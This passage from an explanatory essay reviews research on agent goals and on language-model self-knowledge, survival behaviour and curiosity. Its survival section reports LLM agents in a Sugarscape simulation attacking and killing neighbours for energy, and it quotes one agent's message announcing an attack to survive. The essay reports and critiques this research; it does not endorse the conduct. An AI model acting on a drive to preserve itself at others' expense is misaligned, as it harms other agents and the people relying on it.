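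Another repair changes the hypotheses AIXI can consider. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of those worlds can contain an agent like itself. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An agent with this device can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, so it can reason properly about rivals. However, it still receives its observations from outside, and the device alone doesn't enable it to predict what would happen if a rival got into its memory.

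An agent needs neither repair in order to want something. The knowledge-seeking agent values information before anyone corrects its model of the world, and a better model would only help it stay intact while it learned.

### Goals that depend on the agent

All these agents have a fixed goal, whereas people keep inventing new ones. One man set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it use what he calls a subjective function, a way of rating possible goals that depends on features of the agent itself. His main example is expected prediction error:

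appeal of a goal = value the agent would actually get from pursuing it − value it currently expects

The table uses invented numbers to show how this works.

| Goal | Actual value | Agent's estimate | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a familiar maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cross a stream | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Climb a slippery bank | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Open a gate that is locked for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

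As the agent learns to cross the stream, its estimate rises towards 0.6 and the goal becomes less attractive, so the agent moves on to something else. MAGELLAN's agent goes back to skills it is losing, but this one avoids the bank because the result there is likely to be worse than it expects.

An agent free to choose what it finds rewarding could decide that everything is highly rewarding. Gershman's rule discourages this because the agent's expectations would rise to match, leaving no pleasant surprises. The rule also ends the motivational regress one level higher. The agent can ask why it should cross the stream, and the answer is that crossing would go better than it expects. But it cannot ask why that should matter, because it did not choose the rule.

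The rule probably does not describe curiosity. Gershman uses it to explain why people sometimes avoid information. For example, some people at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and decline a genetic test. A curious person may want to know even if the news is likely to be bad. An agent that follows the rule is better described as looking for good surprises than for information.

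The rule does involve the agent's own knowledge, because the agent has to predict where its estimates are too low. Haber and colleagues gave their self-model a similar job. Gershman has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm, so it is unclear how well an agent could make such predictions. "Subjective" also means less than it suggests, because, as with hunger, one can treat the relevant features of the agent as part of its surroundings and get an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the same solution. Gershman keeps the two separate mainly because an agent has much less to compute if it first picks a goal and then works out how to reach it.

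He does mention one situation in which this kind of bookkeeping would not be enough, which is when an agent cannot tell which thing in its model of the world is itself. Suppose a video game shows ten identical characters, one of which the player controls. She sees that the third character from the left is about to walk into a pit, and she wants her own character to survive. She may still do nothing, like the woman who watched a stranger's open bag on the security monitor, because she can't act on that motive until she has moved the controls and seen which character is hers.

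## Language-model agents: self-knowledge, survival behaviour and curiosity

Language models use the word "I" fluently whether or not anything inside them corresponds to it. They learn to predict text, and people have written a great deal about doubting themselves, fearing death and wanting to find things out. A model can therefore produce "I'm not sure", "I don't want to die" and "I wonder why" without having self-knowledge, a drive to survive or curiosity. Researchers have tested for each of the three by changing what happens inside the models, or by turning them into agents, which means connecting them to software that carries out the actions they write and feeds back the results.

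### Injected thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested self-knowledge by altering a model's internal activity and then asking the model about it. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recorded the activations that followed a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added this difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

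To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

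In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer. When he asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, the model tended to answer that it had intended the word. The model seems to compare its output with its earlier activity, a little as a fly compares the moving scene with the turn it has just made.

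Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, the state must cause the description, and the model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state as a state of its own before describing it. This last condition comes closest to self-awareness, and he has only indirect evidence for it. He calls models' introspective ability "highly unreliable" and accepts that the mechanism may be shallow. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), he avoids the term "self-awareness".

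This caution seems right. If a smoke alarm played a recording of "I smell smoke", the alarm would be accurate and smoke would cause the recording, but the word "I" would add nothing. In Lindsey's main experiment, the prompt had already supplied the idea of an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often but named far fewer concepts correctly. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it was.

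Some of these reports may just reflect a willingness to agree with strange questions. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at that setting. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had.

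What remains resembles the ignorance signal that Carruthers attributes to a rat pup, but it affects only the answer to someone else's question and does not prompt exploration.

### Where the signal comes from

Nobody trained these models to detect injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which the ability appears. A version of the model Gemma trained only to predict text claimed to detect an injected thought about 42% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Across successive saved versions of another model, OLMo, false claims fell to nearly zero only after developers trained it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

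The model's reports also depend on what its developers trained it to deny. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A success rate such as Lindsey's 20% may therefore underestimate what a model can detect. The result also shows that a simple form of self-monitoring can arise as a by-product, without solving any problem for the system, though it may have arisen differently in animals.

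*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports by adapting tests in which monkeys may decline a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. A model that can tell what it knows should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test. The highest correlation for 17 models on four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

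Carruthers and Williams would object, as they do about monkeys, that the model may be judging the question rather than itself. To address this, Ackerman controlled for each question's length, topic and, where available, difficulty as rated by people. For some models, he also controlled for their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The correlation of 0.3 remained after these adjustments. Models therefore probably have a weak signal of their own confidence, though a question could be hard for a model in ways these measures don't capture.

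His second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, without the answer it gave, and is told that its answer was wrong. It then has to give a different answer, which requires working out what it would have said. Some recent models had modest success. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer ones did better in both games.

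### Agents that avoid dying

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent sees a small area around it. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. They receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

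The agents looked for food anyway, and the best collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In a version without attacks or sharing, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially.

Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests. In the first, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the second, an agent had orders to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or across poison that would soon kill it. The table shows how often the agents attacked or shared in the first test and followed orders in the second.

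| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
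| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but they say it is still unclear whether the agents form real goals or match patterns in text.

The results in the table don't fit a single survival instinct well. If one drive caused both behaviours, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and crossed the poison in every trial, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually refused to cross. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" also cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17%. Every figure is a multiple of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials, and small differences mean little.

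Survival behaviour is not obviously linked to self-knowledge either. Ackerman found no alternative explanation for the GPT models' performance in his second game. Those models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, yet in the other study GPT-4o attacked in most trials and GPT-4.1 in none. This comparison is loose, because the two studies had different aims and Ackerman's conclusion is about the GPT models as a group.

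Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' survival behaviour to the reasoning about survival that fills human writing. People who write about decisions, resources and conflict usually assume that staying alive matters, and a model that learns to predict their writing picks up the same assumption. This would also explain how the agents escape the motivational regress, since they learned from text by people who already saw death as bad.

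If this is right, the behaviour is not evidence that survival pressure shaped the models. Evolution by natural selection needs inherited differences that affect which individuals survive and reproduce. In this simulation, an agent's "offspring" is another copy of the same language model, and an agent's death does not change the model that was running it. Developers had already fixed the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, by training the models to predict text and give answers that people preferred. Natural selection did shape the people who wrote the text, so the models' concern for survival comes indirectly from human evolution, through that text.

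This role is easy to recognise from the instructions, in which the agent will "die" without energy and can "attack and kill" others. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder words for attacking, but they kept the statement about dying. A more informative test would give the agents the same rules without mentioning life or death, perhaps by describing energy as a number that must stay above zero for the session to continue.

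One result comes closer to curiosity. In a world with two rich patches of food, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept travelling. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a lasting drive to explore. But the agents might have kept moving out of habit, and Masumori and Ikegami did not check whether they went where they had most to learn.

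### Five commitments

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of check separates curiosity from mere variety. One co-author, Jürgen Schmidhuber, built the first formally curious machines. The paper argues that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", meaning by chance. Developers can make a model's answers more varied by having it choose less probable words, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Neither method changes what the model predicts about the world it acts in.

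Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. A stochastic agent generates many hypotheses, tests them in an arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context, the text the model can consider at once. It doesn't predict which experiment would teach it most. A curious agent chooses experiments by how much it expects to learn from them. Suppose it thinks the material is equally likely to be a metal or a semiconductor. Weighing the sample yields 0 bits of information if both would weigh the same. Heating it and measuring its electrical resistance yields 1 bit, because resistance rises with temperature in a metal and typically falls in a semiconductor. The curious agent therefore heats it first.

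Amayuelas and colleagues break this behaviour down into four commitments and propose a test for each. They add a fifth commitment for agents that have to find their own problems.

| Commitment | With the new material | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the result of each experiment under rival hypotheses | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | It revises the hypotheses after each result | Its predictions improve more than those of an agent that did not see the results |
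| Act to learn | It runs the most informative experiment | It prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task |
| Retain the improvement | It carries the revised hypotheses into later experiments | Its predictions stay accurate when its context is cleared, but not when its stored memory is cleared as well |
| Choose what to investigate | It decides for itself which material or problem to study | None |

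None of these commitments requires self-awareness, but acting to learn requires a self-model in the broad sense, because the agent has to estimate where its own predictions will improve. MAGELLAN does this by estimating its learning progress.

The first commitment rules out some existing "curiosity" bonuses. A training method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration rewards a language model for answers with high perplexity, which measures how improbable the model itself finds the words it has produced:

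perplexity = 1 / (typical probability of each word)

The typical probability here is a geometric mean. If the model gives every word in an answer a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every word 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers can be useful, since one failed idea does less harm when there are many different ones. They object that the bonus depends only on the model's own output, so the agent could earn it by describing the material in unusual words without running any experiments. An agent can therefore monitor its own hesitation, and in that sense have a self-model, without being curious about anything.

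The requirement that a curious agent retain what it learns seems too strong. A person with severe amnesia who asks what is in a parcel is curious, even if she will forget the answer by evening. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful, but an agent can be motivated to gain information without it.

### Does learning within the context count?

One objection Amayuelas and colleagues consider is that language models already learn from what is in their context. After reading the results of ten experiments on the material, a model will usually predict the eleventh better than it predicted the first, though its weights have not changed. They grant that this learning can meet the first two commitments, with some limitations. They argue that it fails the third because the model does not choose its actions for what they will teach it, and the fourth because the improvement disappears when the results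 drop out of the context.

A second objection is that training by trial and error does change a model's weights. They answer that this training normally happens before anyone uses the agent, so it cannot help the agent revise a prediction in response to what it has just seen.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether learning within the context could provide the missing motive. They trained one network to predict observations from its context and then froze it. They trained a second network to choose actions, and rewarded it for each observation that helped the first network predict later ones:

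reward for an observation = sum over later observations of (log₂ of their probability with it in the context − log₂ of their probability with it hidden)

Suppose the first network assigns a later result a probability of 1/2 when given the observation and 1/4 without it. The observation scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit for that result. A burst of static scores zero because it does not help to predict anything else.

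One experiment used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which one colour produced misleading feedback. Agents rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while agents with the new reward still learned the code well. The results were similar when agents had to map an unknown function with some very noisy regions. In that task, the new reward worked as well as training the agents directly on how accurately they mapped the function.

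In both tasks, the result of an action does not depend on what the agent did before, whereas in a maze, where a step leads depends on where the agent is standing. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for worlds where earlier actions can affect later results, no reward calculated from a finite number of the first network's predictions will always equal the true information gain on average. Amayuelas and colleagues take this to mean that the method works only when actions do not change the environment. That goes further than the proof, which rules out a perfectly accurate reward but not a useful one. Elmoznino and colleagues did not test their reward in a maze.

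The experiments partly support both sides. In-context learning was good enough to drive curious exploration, but only after the researchers added a reward for learning and a second network to pursue that reward.

### Agents that overlook the answer

A further objection is that agents with tools already explore, since they run commands and read the results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use what they find by placing complete task solutions where the agents were likely to come across them. In a set of everyday digital tasks, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". One agent saw this text in 97.54% of its attempts and used the command in 0.53%. In a set of programming and system tasks, three agents found the solution file in about 80% of attempts but opened or ran it in only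 37–50%.

The agents might have suspected a trap or wanted to avoid cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' written reasoning, and it found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as suspicious. In most cases, the reasoning did not mention the solution. This makes deliberate avoidance less likely, though a trained habit of leaving answer keys alone might not appear in an agent's written reasoning.

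On the programming and system tasks, one agent used the solution in 11% of attempts when it reasoned briefly and in 37% when it reasoned at length. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to look into what they had found, although they completed more tasks. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to make use of unexpected information, and none worked.

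Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents used a file or a command. They did not measure the agents' predictions, although Amayuelas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents with tools do not measurably improve their predictions. The solutions also had an obvious payoff, so an agent that opened one might have done so only to finish its task. The study is better evidence that agents overlook things they were not looking for, which would make it hard for them to become curious about anything unexpected. All three agents ran on models with publicly available weights, and the leading commercial models of 2026 may do better.

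The claim that current agents explore by chance is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when a model's relevant processing is hidden, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. A model might well compare possible experiments in its written reasoning before choosing one. Amayuelas and colleagues' test for acting to learn could show whether the model prefers the informative experiment for its own sake, but they report no results from the test.

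They also describe some language-model systems that meet part of their standard. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves, chooses actions that expose errors in its predictions, and revises the list. They count it as meeting the first four commitments, although its weights never change and people specify the range of hypotheses. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after testing the hypothesis on real data, and rewards its search for finding large changes in that belief. It chooses its own questions, but only about data people give it.
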